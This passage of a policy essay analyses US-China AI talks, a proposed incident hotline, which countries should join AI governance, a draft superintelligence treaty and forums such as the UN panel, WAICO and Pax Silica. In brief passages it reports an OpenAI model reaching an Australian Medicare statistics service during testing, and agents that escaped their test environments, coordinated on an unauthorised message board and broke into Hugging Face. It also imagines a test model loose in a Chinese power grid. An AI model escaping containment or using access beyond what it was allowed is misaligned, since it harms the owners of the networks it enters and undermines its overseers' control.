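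Neither government has published a list of topics for the dialogue. Bessent expected to cover checks before release and human oversight, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary included neither. Checks before release are important because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

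### Who agreed to what on military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

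These statements describe different commitments. The first covers every military decision, including where to send a supply truck. The other two cover only major actions, and Bessent did not say what makes an action major. Sinking a patrol boat near Taiwan might count as major for one government but not the other. A human can also be "involved" without being in control. An officer who has two minutes to approve 200 targets chosen by a machine is involved but can't examine most of them. The sentence from Lima is much narrower but clearer, because it names one decision and requires human control over it.

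The official Chinese account of the meeting does not confirm Bessent's claim. Its closest statement is a general remark by Xi that the countries should keep AI under human control, which does not mention armed forces. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

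Bessent may still be right. Governments leave many things out of their accounts of meetings, and Chinese officials have called for human control of AI for years, so Xi had little reason to refuse. But two months earlier, Trump's description of China's position on AI had not matched what Xi said that day. The American account alone is therefore weak evidence of a Chinese promise. Even if Xi agreed in conversation, Beijing could later deny it without contradicting its own account of the meeting. The two governments could settle the matter by publishing the same sentence, as they did in 2024.

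### The November round and the meeting in Miami

It is not clear whether the round of talks due in November took place. In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Bessent said that the two countries had begun work, on Trump's instructions, on a new round of dialogue (Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026)). By 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a round of the dialogue, and on 24 November Caixin still described the round as planned for that month.

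Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting since then. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the meeting. But nobody defined "minimum guardrails" in that conversation, so it is a poor substitute for a meeting of people who could. If the round was only delayed, the delay is short by the standards of these talks, since Bessent's four to eight weeks turned into about four months.

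Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The other large economies in the G20 may not get much attention. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda. According to AsiaOne, the two presidents appeared to have the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce left to discuss after Shenzhen. AsiaOne did not mention AI, but Trump and Xi could still use the meeting to settle details of the incident channel or to publish a sentence on military decisions.

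### How an incident channel works

An incident channel is a direct line by which one government warns another of a serious AI event. People often compare it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. An expert quoted in China Daily pointed out that the two governments worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely, and thought China and the United States could do the same with AI. A useful warning depends on five steps:

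1. Detection: someone notices that a model has done something dangerous. This will usually be the company running the model, which then has to tell its government.
2. Threshold: the government decides whether the event is serious enough to report. If the threshold is too low, trivial alerts will bury the important ones. If it is too high, the other side will hear nothing about near misses.
3. Message: an official sends the facts, such as what the model did, when it started, which systems it reached and whether it is still running.
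4. Reply: someone at the other end confirms receipt, asks questions and describes what their own side can see.
5. Action: the sender stops the model, the receiver isolates the affected machines, and both hold back from retaliating while they find out what happened.

The two governments have publicly agreed only that the channel should exist. EconoTimes reported that they have not said who would staff it, what counts as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack unless both share criteria for reporting and an understanding of how to respond. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has also raised the danger of such a mistake.

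### A model in the wrong network

An accident of this kind has already happened. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Because Australia is an American ally, nobody had much reason to suspect an attack.

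Suppose an American company is testing how well a new model can hack. The model is meant to attack a simulated network, but a configuration error lets it reach the internet, and it breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company.

At first the American company notices nothing wrong, because its records show a model attacking a network, as expected. Six hours later, engineers at the power company find an intruder moving from the billing system towards the controls. The intruder is using an American cloud provider and techniques that state hackers also use, so the engineers can't know that it is a runaway test. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. Neither government has described a procedure for the victim's government to ask whether an intrusion is an accident.

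After 20 hours the American company discovers the error and shuts the model down. The company may not consider the incident serious, because the model damaged nothing and took no data. The Chinese government would almost certainly disagree, because the model was moving toward the controls of a power grid. Washington should have sent a warning as soon as it knew if the threshold for warnings depends on the kind of network, but need not send one if the threshold depends on damage. Both governments could therefore believe they were following the agreement.

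If Washington did send a message ten hours after the shutdown, describing an "AI safety incident", the natural Chinese translation would be *anquan shijian*, which can equally mean a security incident, the usual term for a hacking attack. "SI incident" might be worse, because a reader could think a machine beyond human control is in the power grid.

Chinese analysts then have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack might also call it an accident. Their decision depends on how often such messages are true. In a hypothetical set of 100 such intrusions, 10 are accidents and 90 are attacks. Washington reports 9 of the accidents and falsely describes 27 of the attacks as accidents. The analysts would then receive 36 messages, only 9 of them true. If each message had to include records that are hard to fake, the number of false messages might fall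 from 27 to an average of 2.7.

| What the Chinese analysts have | Chance that the intrusion was an accident |
|---|---|
| No channel, so no message either way | 10% |
| A bare message that it was an accident | 25% |
| A message with records they can check | 77% |
| A channel that could carry bare messages, but no message | Less than 2% |

A message alone helps, but the analysts would still think an attack three times as likely as an accident. Records would help much more, but they might reveal how the model hacks and how the company tests it, which is some of the information the United States least wants to share. Kyle Chan, now a Brookings fellow, suggests starting with limited, nonsensitive technical information. In this case, the two governments could agree in advance to share a few details, such as the internet addresses the model used and when it was active. The power company could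 compare these with its own records.

The last row of the table shows a danger that the channel creates. Analysts would learn nothing from silence if there were no channel, but once there is one, they might expect an honest government to warn them and so take silence as a sign of guilt. In this example, the Chinese side would hear nothing for the first 20 hours because the American company had not yet noticed its mistake. The two governments could reduce this danger by giving the victim's government the right to ask, and by agreeing how long the other side has to investigate before anyone draws conclusions from its silence.

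While it waits for an answer, the Chinese side might break into the American company's servers to find out what the intruder was. American officials would then see Chinese hackers inside a leading AI company and might respond with an intrusion of their own, so an accident could lead to two deliberate ones. A rule on what each side may do during the wait could prevent this.

The same accident could be more dangerous if a Chinese model were found in an American water utility, because the evidence of Chinese state hacking would make American officials more suspicious from the start. It might also be unclear who should send the warning. If a company in Brazil had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and lost control of it, the Chinese government might not know about the incident or consider the model its own.

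### How much inclusion the channel involves

On the scale of five degrees of inclusion, the channel ranks above consultation and attendance. Both governments are roughly signatories, because each has committed in writing to setting one up, although they published separate texts instead of signing a common one. The military understanding ranks lower because only one of the two governments has described it in any detail.

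Neither government is bound in practice to warn the other. A duty to report incidents means little when nobody has defined an incident, because a government could always say that an event was not serious enough to report. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with their hotline. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. An AI incident is harder to define than a nuclear explosion, but Washington and Beijing could begin with a short list of incidents, such as a model entering another country's electricity, water or hospital network without permission.

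With such a list, the channel would reach the fourth degree, and for some incidents it would partly reach the fifth without inspectors. A country that found a foreign model in its own power grid, and could trace it, would know whether the other government had sent a warning. It would have no such check on accidents that stayed inside the other country's laboratories, and those are also the accidents the other government could hide most easily.

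## Which other governments should take part

The incident channel connects only the United States and China, so it would not have helped Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into Australia's Medicare statistics service. A third country could also undermine a deal between the two by building the kind of system they had agreed not to build. Whether such a deal is enough depends first on how much of the danger comes from those two countries.

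### Where the risk lies

Suppose five countries develop AI, and each has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that all five get through a year safely is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the combined risk of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If two of the countries instead have a 4% risk each and the other three have 0.5% each, the combined risk is similar. The table shows the combined risk when some of the countries halve their own risk. All the numbers are invented.

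| Yearly risk | Nobody acts | The first two halve their risk | The other three halve theirs | All five halve theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in every country | 9.6% | 7.8% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| 4% in the first two, 0.5% in the other three | 9.2% | 5.4% | 8.5% | 4.7% |

If five countries all carry the same risk, a deal between two of them achieves about 39% of what a deal among all five could. If those two carry most of the risk, their deal achieves about 84%, and a deal among the other three would achieve very little.

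Frontier AI currently looks more like the second case. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China have over four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites South Korea's science ministry, which counted 59 notable American models in 2025, 35 Chinese ones and eight South Korean ones. Notable models aren't necessarily dangerous, but the most capable models also come from the United States and China.

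The risks are not really independent, so a deal between two countries could be better or worse than it looks in the table. If the other three countries mostly use American and Chinese models, safer models would reduce their risk too. The total in the first row could then fall to 4.9%, even though only two governments had acted. But strict rules in the two leading countries might drive developers elsewhere. In the second row, the deal's whole benefit would disappear if the risk in each of the other three countries rose from 0.5% to about 1.9%.

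Other countries would also have time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough estimates from 2025, but they suggest that two governments could start an agreement without being able to sustain it.

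### What other governments need

Japan supplies machines and materials for making chips, but it depends on American processors. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in its Noetra project, which is developing models to run machines in factories, hospitals and transport. According to Brookings, the project plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export policy.

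That exposure is a practical problem even for allies. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Japan therefore needs reliable access to American technology as well as its own industrial AI.

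Brazil is a large market with much less control over the technology. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* reported that at the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, Brazil joined countries such as India and South Africa in pressing for data governance, ethical guidelines and digital infrastructure that everyone can use. An opinion article, Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026), attributes such demands to the fear that countries like Brazil will become "data mines, testing grounds, or surveillance customers" for foreign powers. The Carnegie Endowment found in July 2025 that American AI strategy had mostly overlooked Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and similar countries. It warned that without a real American offer, these countries might ignore complaints about their growing use of Chinese technology.

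Zambia has very little computing power, and its diplomats have concentrated on getting help with the basics. Zambia and China lead a group of about 80 countries at the United Nations, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The group focuses on "capacity-building", which includes training, infrastructure and access to technology. That focus is imperfect evidence of what Zambians need, because it also suits China, which wants customers and allies in Africa. But a country can't do much with AI without engineers and data centres.

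Free open-weight models are especially valuable to such a country. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026, while the G7 was discussing access to American models for "trusted partners", China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation. A government that doubts it will ever count as a trusted partner has good reason to prefer a model it can download and keep.

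The European Union wants to develop more of its own AI and remain free to regulate AI from elsewhere. Its leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that António Costa, who chairs their meetings, called for faster adoption and fewer critical dependencies. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described plans for seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, costing around €30 billion in total. At most €10 billion would be public money. The full sum is a small fraction of what the biggest American companies are spending on AI this year.

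The day before the Dublin meeting, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries had concerns about an American plan to expand Pax Silica, an AI supply chain alliance, into a wider economic security pact. They objected to vague definitions and the term "superintelligence", and worried that the plan could limit their freedom to regulate.

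A deal between Washington and Beijing could harm these countries without either government intending it. Limits on open-weight models might cost American and Chinese companies some business but leave Zambia without any advanced models it can afford. Limits on chips could stop Noetra from training models for Japanese factories, even if nobody thought those models were dangerous. American and Chinese negotiators would have little reason to look for such problems unless somebody at the talks raised them.

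### Four grounds for a seat

People may think a country should take part in AI governance because it could build dangerous systems, controls something others need to build them, would suffer if such systems failed, or would have to live under the rules. These reasons favour different countries and support different kinds of inclusion.

| Ground | Countries it favours | The part it supports |
|---|---|---|
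| Ability to build dangerous systems | The United States and China, with South Korea and France some way behind | Accepting limits and inspections |
| Control of a needed supply | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Joining any agreement about chips |
| Exposure to harm | Nearly every country, including Australia | Getting warnings and safety information |
| A right to a say in rules one must live under | Every country the rules bind, including Brazil and Zambia | Being consulted and voting |

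The ability to build frontier models is a practical reason to include a country, because an agreement to limit these models achieves little without the countries that can build them, however badly they behave. But if only countries with this ability can take part, other governments have a reason to acquire it. In the second row of the risk table, if the three smaller developers expanded until each carried a risk of 2%, the total would rise from 9.2% to 13.3%. Including the smaller developers before they reached the frontier would be safer than requiring them to reach it first.

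Some governments also matter in practice because they control parts of the chip supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that American export controls depend on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Any agreement that tracked chips from the factory would depend on them too. Their power is limited because some American export rules reach chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, and because they rely on American processors, models and cloud services. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their position as a threat, because doing so would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid.

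Countries are harder to rank by exposure. A poor country may have badly defended hospitals but few machines for an attacker to reach, while a rich one has better defences and much more to lose. Australia shows that a country can be exposed without having a frontier developer or a bad relationship with the country where the model comes from. Exposure alone is a weak reason to let a government inspect foreign laboratories, but it is a strong reason to tell that government when a model is loose in its networks, which would only require extending the incident channel.

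Whether a government has a right to a say in AI rules depends on what the rules require of it. If the United States and China agreed to limit only their own companies, Brazilians might regret the slower progress, but Brazil would not have to obey the limits. If the two governments decided which AI models Brazilian universities could train, Brazil would have the same claim to a vote that people have on any law they must obey. A say matters for safety as well as fairness, because a government that had no say in a rule will probably put less effort into enforcing it. People who think safety justifies almost any means may give fairness little weight, but they still have this reason to give such governments a say.

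### Small groups and universal agreements

If every country with some claim to a seat got one, the agreement would be close to universal. The main argument for a small-group agreement, limited to a few chosen countries, is that it can be stricter and quicker. Suppose a demanding rule needs everyone's consent, and each government has a 90% chance of accepting it, independently of the others. Two governments will both accept it 81% of the time and ten will all accept it 35% of the time, but 190 will almost never all accept it. Negotiators can weaken the rule until the most reluctant government accepts it, or let some governments stay out.

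The UN's record so far fits this pattern. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American and a Chinese resolution on AI. Both passed without a vote, and neither is binding. But small groups aren't always quick or united. The European Union joined Pax Silica only in June 2026, after France initially opposed it.

Small groups are also vulnerable to free riding. A country outside the agreement benefits when the members make AI safer, without paying for tests or delaying its own models. It may gain even more if developers move there to avoid the rules. The usual remedy is to reserve something valuable for members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that inspectors had found compliant with safety rules. A country that refused to join would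 then struggle to train a frontier model.

This remedy works only if all the important suppliers are members. For now, a few American allies could make it work, because China can't produce enough advanced chips for itself. But if Huawei ever has chips to spare, excluded countries could buy them unless China is also a member. The free-rider problem therefore gives the United States a reason to include China even in an agreement that keeps most countries out.

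Excluding countries has a political drawback. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a common criticism that a club of technologically advanced states would create or deepen a global hierarchy. Critics say the same of the rules on nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is nearly universal, with 191 members, but it allows only five of them to have nuclear weapons. The treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea withdrew.

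In that case, the leading powers agreed first. According to one account in the same review, the nuclear treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in stopping nuclear weapons from spreading. If AI follows the same course, a universal treaty will have to wait until the United States and China reach a similar understanding. In the meantime, other governments could still agree on less demanding matters, such as how to report accidents.

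Governments can choose between small and universal agreements separately for each rule. Limits on frontier training mainly have to include the few countries that can do it and those that supply the chips. Warnings about accidents become more useful with every country that receives them, and sending them to one more takes little extra effort. Technical standards for AI agents are somewhere in between, since a small group can write them but most countries will end up using them.

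### A treaty run by two countries

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a small executive council to lead an agreement with obligations for nearly every country. The council would at first include only the United States and China, but could later add other members. It would decide by consensus, pay for the organisation and appoint its head. Each council member could veto decisions of the technical body that ran the system from day to day. Other countries could attend some council discussions by invitation.

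The council would have power over far more than American and Chinese laboratories. Any country that joined would have to keep groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require inspectors representing the United States and China to be physically present and approve in writing, and either could refuse. Sixteen H100s reach the lower threshold in about a week, so a university in São Paulo could need permission from both powers for a fairly modest project. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

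Treaty members would deny non-members advanced AI chips and the means to make them. If a non-member seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger groups of chips, and could still face an attack afterwards.

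The drafters have two main reasons for concentrating power this way. They think no agreement on AI can work without the United States and China, and they want the rules to change as fast as the technology, which is easier when fewer governments have to consent. They expect nearly all other states to join eventually, either to gain security and access to AI infrastructure or because of sanctions. If the drafters are right that even one developer anywhere could end human life by building superintelligence, a country's wish to be left alone counts for very little.

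The need for speed doesn't justify all the powers the draft treaty gives the council. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could already change the main limits immediately for up to 30 days, and the council would be needed only to make those changes last. But the council could also amend the treaty without anyone else's consent, while other members could only recommend amendments. All members would meet every three years to review the treaty, which leaves time for a wider vote on permanent changes. A two-country council could keep its emergency powers while a larger assembly approved amendments.

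The United States and China might refuse to join a treaty that others could amend against their wishes. As a compromise, amendments could require the consent of both countries and a majority of the other members. This would make amendments harder to pass, but the drafters already want the treaty to be hard to weaken. They compare their council to the 35-country board that oversees international nuclear inspections.

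Taiwan would be in the oddest position, because its role as the main maker of AI chips gives it one of the best claims to a seat, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept it as a member. The drafters suggest following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan is outside the treaty but considers itself bound by its principles and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the inspection agency. This would be workable, but it would bind a crucial supplier to rules it had no vote on.

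Other governments do not appear to have commented publicly on the draft, but the reaction to the talks between Trump and Xi gives some idea of what they might say. After the September summit, the economist Alicia García Herrero complained that Europe had "no seat at the AI table". *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) noted that European law already provides for testing models and reporting incidents, and that eight EU members had backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. Neither the United States nor China had shown any interest in using Europe's rules, and García Herrero wrote that without leverage such rules are only "a customs regime for other people's technology".

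Europe's complaint is about lost influence. Poorer countries could object, more basically, that the draft treaty would let two governments authorise force against them under rules they had never accepted. The treaty limits force to what is necessary and proportionate, and has the council review each use of it. But if the United States or China carried out the attack, it would take part in the review, and because the council decides by consensus, it could presumably block any finding against itself.

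### Middle powers acting together

In 2026, politicians and researchers in several countries proposed that the governments between the two superpowers and the poorest states work together. They usually call these countries "middle powers", though there is no agreed list. Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) defines a middle power as an internationally influential country other than the United States or China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about whether to base the term on military and material strength, regional influence, diplomatic conduct or what countries call themselves. A definition based on strength would leave out many of the countries most exposed to harm.

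Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, gave the idea much of its momentum at Davos in January. The University of Bath's *The UK and Canada* recounts that he said the international order had suffered "a rupture, not a transition". Carney wanted countries with enough in common to act together to form coalitions on particular issues. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, took up the idea and recommended new networks of cooperation alongside reformed international institutions and greater national strength.

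Britain has suggested a coalition for AI security. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work on it with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that this should not weaken Britain's close relationship with the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute can test frontier models, which most governments can't do. If Britain's partners shared the cost and the results, they could judge American and Chinese models without relying on either government's word. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to support such cooperation.

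Brookings describes a much larger project in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the cost of computing power, testing, data and some large training runs, while each country kept control of how it used the results. Governments would commit to buying from one another's companies, which would give those companies income. The coalition would concentrate on systems such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care about who controls the technology as well as its price, rather than try to match the superpowers everywhere. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, similarly recommends partnerships between countries with complementary strengths instead of attempts at complete independence.

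Funding is a serious problem, since Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could supply only tens of billions. Member states also compete over where to put data centres and whose companies should benefit. Chatham House has criticised middle powers for failing to pool their resources and gain leverage over the United States and China. It also points to the United Arab Emirates, which instead aligned itself with Washington and became the first foreign partner in the American data-centre project Stargate. A government with money and energy to offer may get more from such a bargain than from a coalition, but it will then depend on American goodwill.

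Some countries don't want to choose between the United States and China. Hass (2025), in *US-China AI Competition*, argues that Southeast Asian countries should keep access to both American and Chinese technology, because being seen as aligned with one power against the other would be dangerous. A middle-power coalition that worked with both powers could suit these countries, but not one that existed mainly to keep Chinese systems out of power grids and hospitals.

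The United States may not leave them that option. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI. According to the draft, countries that joined Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was probably aimed at a new AI organisation led by China, but it didn't mention China, and the wording could cover a coalition of allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings also thinks the United States might respond to such a coalition by attaching conditions to chip licences or using its security relationships to discourage members.

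A coalition that shares testing would let more governments notice a dangerous model without adding to the number of countries that can build one. A coalition that shares training runs could add to that number, which might make the United States and China take it more seriously in negotiations. Most of the industrial systems in the Brookings proposal would be far from the frontier, so the added danger might be small. But a coalition that did train frontier models would need to accept the same limits it asked the United States and China to accept. Britain could propose such terms in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, which includes both countries.

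## International forums and who belongs to them

Besides the G20, governments discuss AI in about a dozen forums. The large ones mostly lack the power to decide anything, and most of the small ones leave out the United States, China or both.

### The United Nations

Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances* reports that the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and summarise the evidence for governments without recommending policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all 193 member states. Neither body can make rules, and both cover only non-military AI.

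The Assembly set up the two bodies without a vote but voted on the panel's members. In February 2026, 117 countries, including China and most American allies, approved the list. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 countries did not vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel still has two American and two Chinese members, and one of its two chairs is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*.

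In September the panel described how a swarm of OpenAI agents had escaped from their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and broken into Hugging Face (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). This account is more useful than a general warning because it gives every government the same description of one accident, from a source that answers to neither Washington nor Beijing. But the panel can't enter a laboratory or demand records, so it can describe only accidents that others disclose.

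A second brief, in November, dealt with how AI models perform in different languages. They perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The big testing institutes are badly placed to solve this problem. The panel recommended that countries test models in their own languages, which even a government with no frontier developer could do, and it would learn something that American and Chinese testers don't know.

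The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). It produced no treaty, and GDN Online reported that its organisers did not intend it to. It did widen attendance. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. Those countries make up more than half of the UN's members, but attending gives them only the second degree of inclusion, being in the room. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

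Unlike these other forums, the Security Council can impose duties on every country. On 23 September 2026 France, as that month's president, convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

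The Council has imposed a narrow rule of this kind before. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required every state to have laws that stop non-state groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, which means the United States and China could each block it. If it passed, as few as nine governments would have bound all 193 UN members. This would be much faster than a universal treaty, but like MIRI's two-country council, it would make most countries obey a rule they had no vote on. Some governments made that complaint in 2004, and many were slow to pass the required laws.

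### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't afford these measures. He urged governments to finish the talks within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that the UN's new panel would give all countries the same evidence and that its new Dialogue would give each of them a voice (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

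The deadline looks unrealistic. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to persuade governments to meet it. In 2023 he asked them to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and in the same speech to the Security Council he was still asking them to start negotiating one. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI days before the Bridgetown summit. The General Assembly could adopt a framework by majority vote over American objections, but companies that own most of the world's AI computing power would be outside it.

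A voluntary framework without the United States might still be worth having if other countries used it when they bought AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed in Bridgetown that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale", she said. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, similarly argued in a video message that companies should have to accept certain safety principles before they could sell in a market. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company could decline to sell there. The European Union is too big to abandon so easily. A condition that many countries copied from one UN text would also be harder to refuse than dozens of different ones.

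A switch that cuts off a country's access to a model protects only that country's users, and only if the model runs on the company's servers. It would not stop an agent running elsewhere from attacking a Barbadian bank. Mottley also agreed that the company responsible for such an agent should have to pay for the damage, but a Barbadian court might need American help to collect the money.

The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mostly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips that would give every country access to a basic amount of computing power.

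### The summits after Bletchley

Governments have held three more summits in the series that began at Bletchley, and each time a different group has signed the main text.

In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement on safety. China took part but signed neither. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.AI, promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. Most of them have since published a framework of some kind. The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and judge their own compliance, but the frameworks have still achieved more than any text governments signed at these summits, because outsiders can at least compare what a company does with what it promised.

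In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In his speech, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. The British government, which had invited China to Bletchley fifteen months earlier, thought the statement lacked practical clarity and did not deal adequately with national security.

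The United States and China both signed the declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, at the first of these summits in the global South (UN India). In all, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it. Its commitments are voluntary, and much of the text is about access to AI and economic growth. Kratsios said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, which suggests that American officials did not think the declaration committed them to any.

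The organisers have also widened the subject. Bletchley was an "AI Safety Summit", Paris an "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit". The wider agenda brought in countries whose main worry, reasonably, is being left behind, but it left leaders less time for the dangers that justified the first summit. The series has no permanent staff or founding treaty, so each host can choose the topics and the guest list. Switzerland, which will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could give safety a larger place again.

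### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded an organisation that does have a treaty, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai. According to the agreement, it will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). The United States is not a member.

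The Chinese foreign ministry has since put the number of founding members at 38. In November China's legislature ratified the agreement, and a ministry spokesperson said China was taking the lead in ratifying it as the initiator and host (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). Ratification is a more serious step than signing a declaration, but it commits a government to belonging to the organisation, and nothing in the published aims would commit it to testing a model or holding one back.

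WAICO's first task is to help developing countries build capacity. At its launch, Xi promised that China would provide 5,000 AI training places over five years. If China shared these equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, each would get about seven a year. Seven more trained engineers a year would be useful to a small country like Laos but would make little difference in one as large as Indonesia.

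China Economic Review describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system, but Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said there that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". That remark applies equally to WAICO, since China is its founder, its host and by far its most advanced developer of AI, although an American listener could take it as an endorsement of China's position.

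### Pax Silica

The American-led group Pax Silica began in December 2025 as an effort to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. In the original *Pax Silica Declaration*, its members affirmed a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that by the summer of 2026 the group included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan. Taiwan's inclusion matters because most other AI forums leave it out. Critics object that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it excludes Canada and Mexico, but Bean still considers it the best placed of similar groups.

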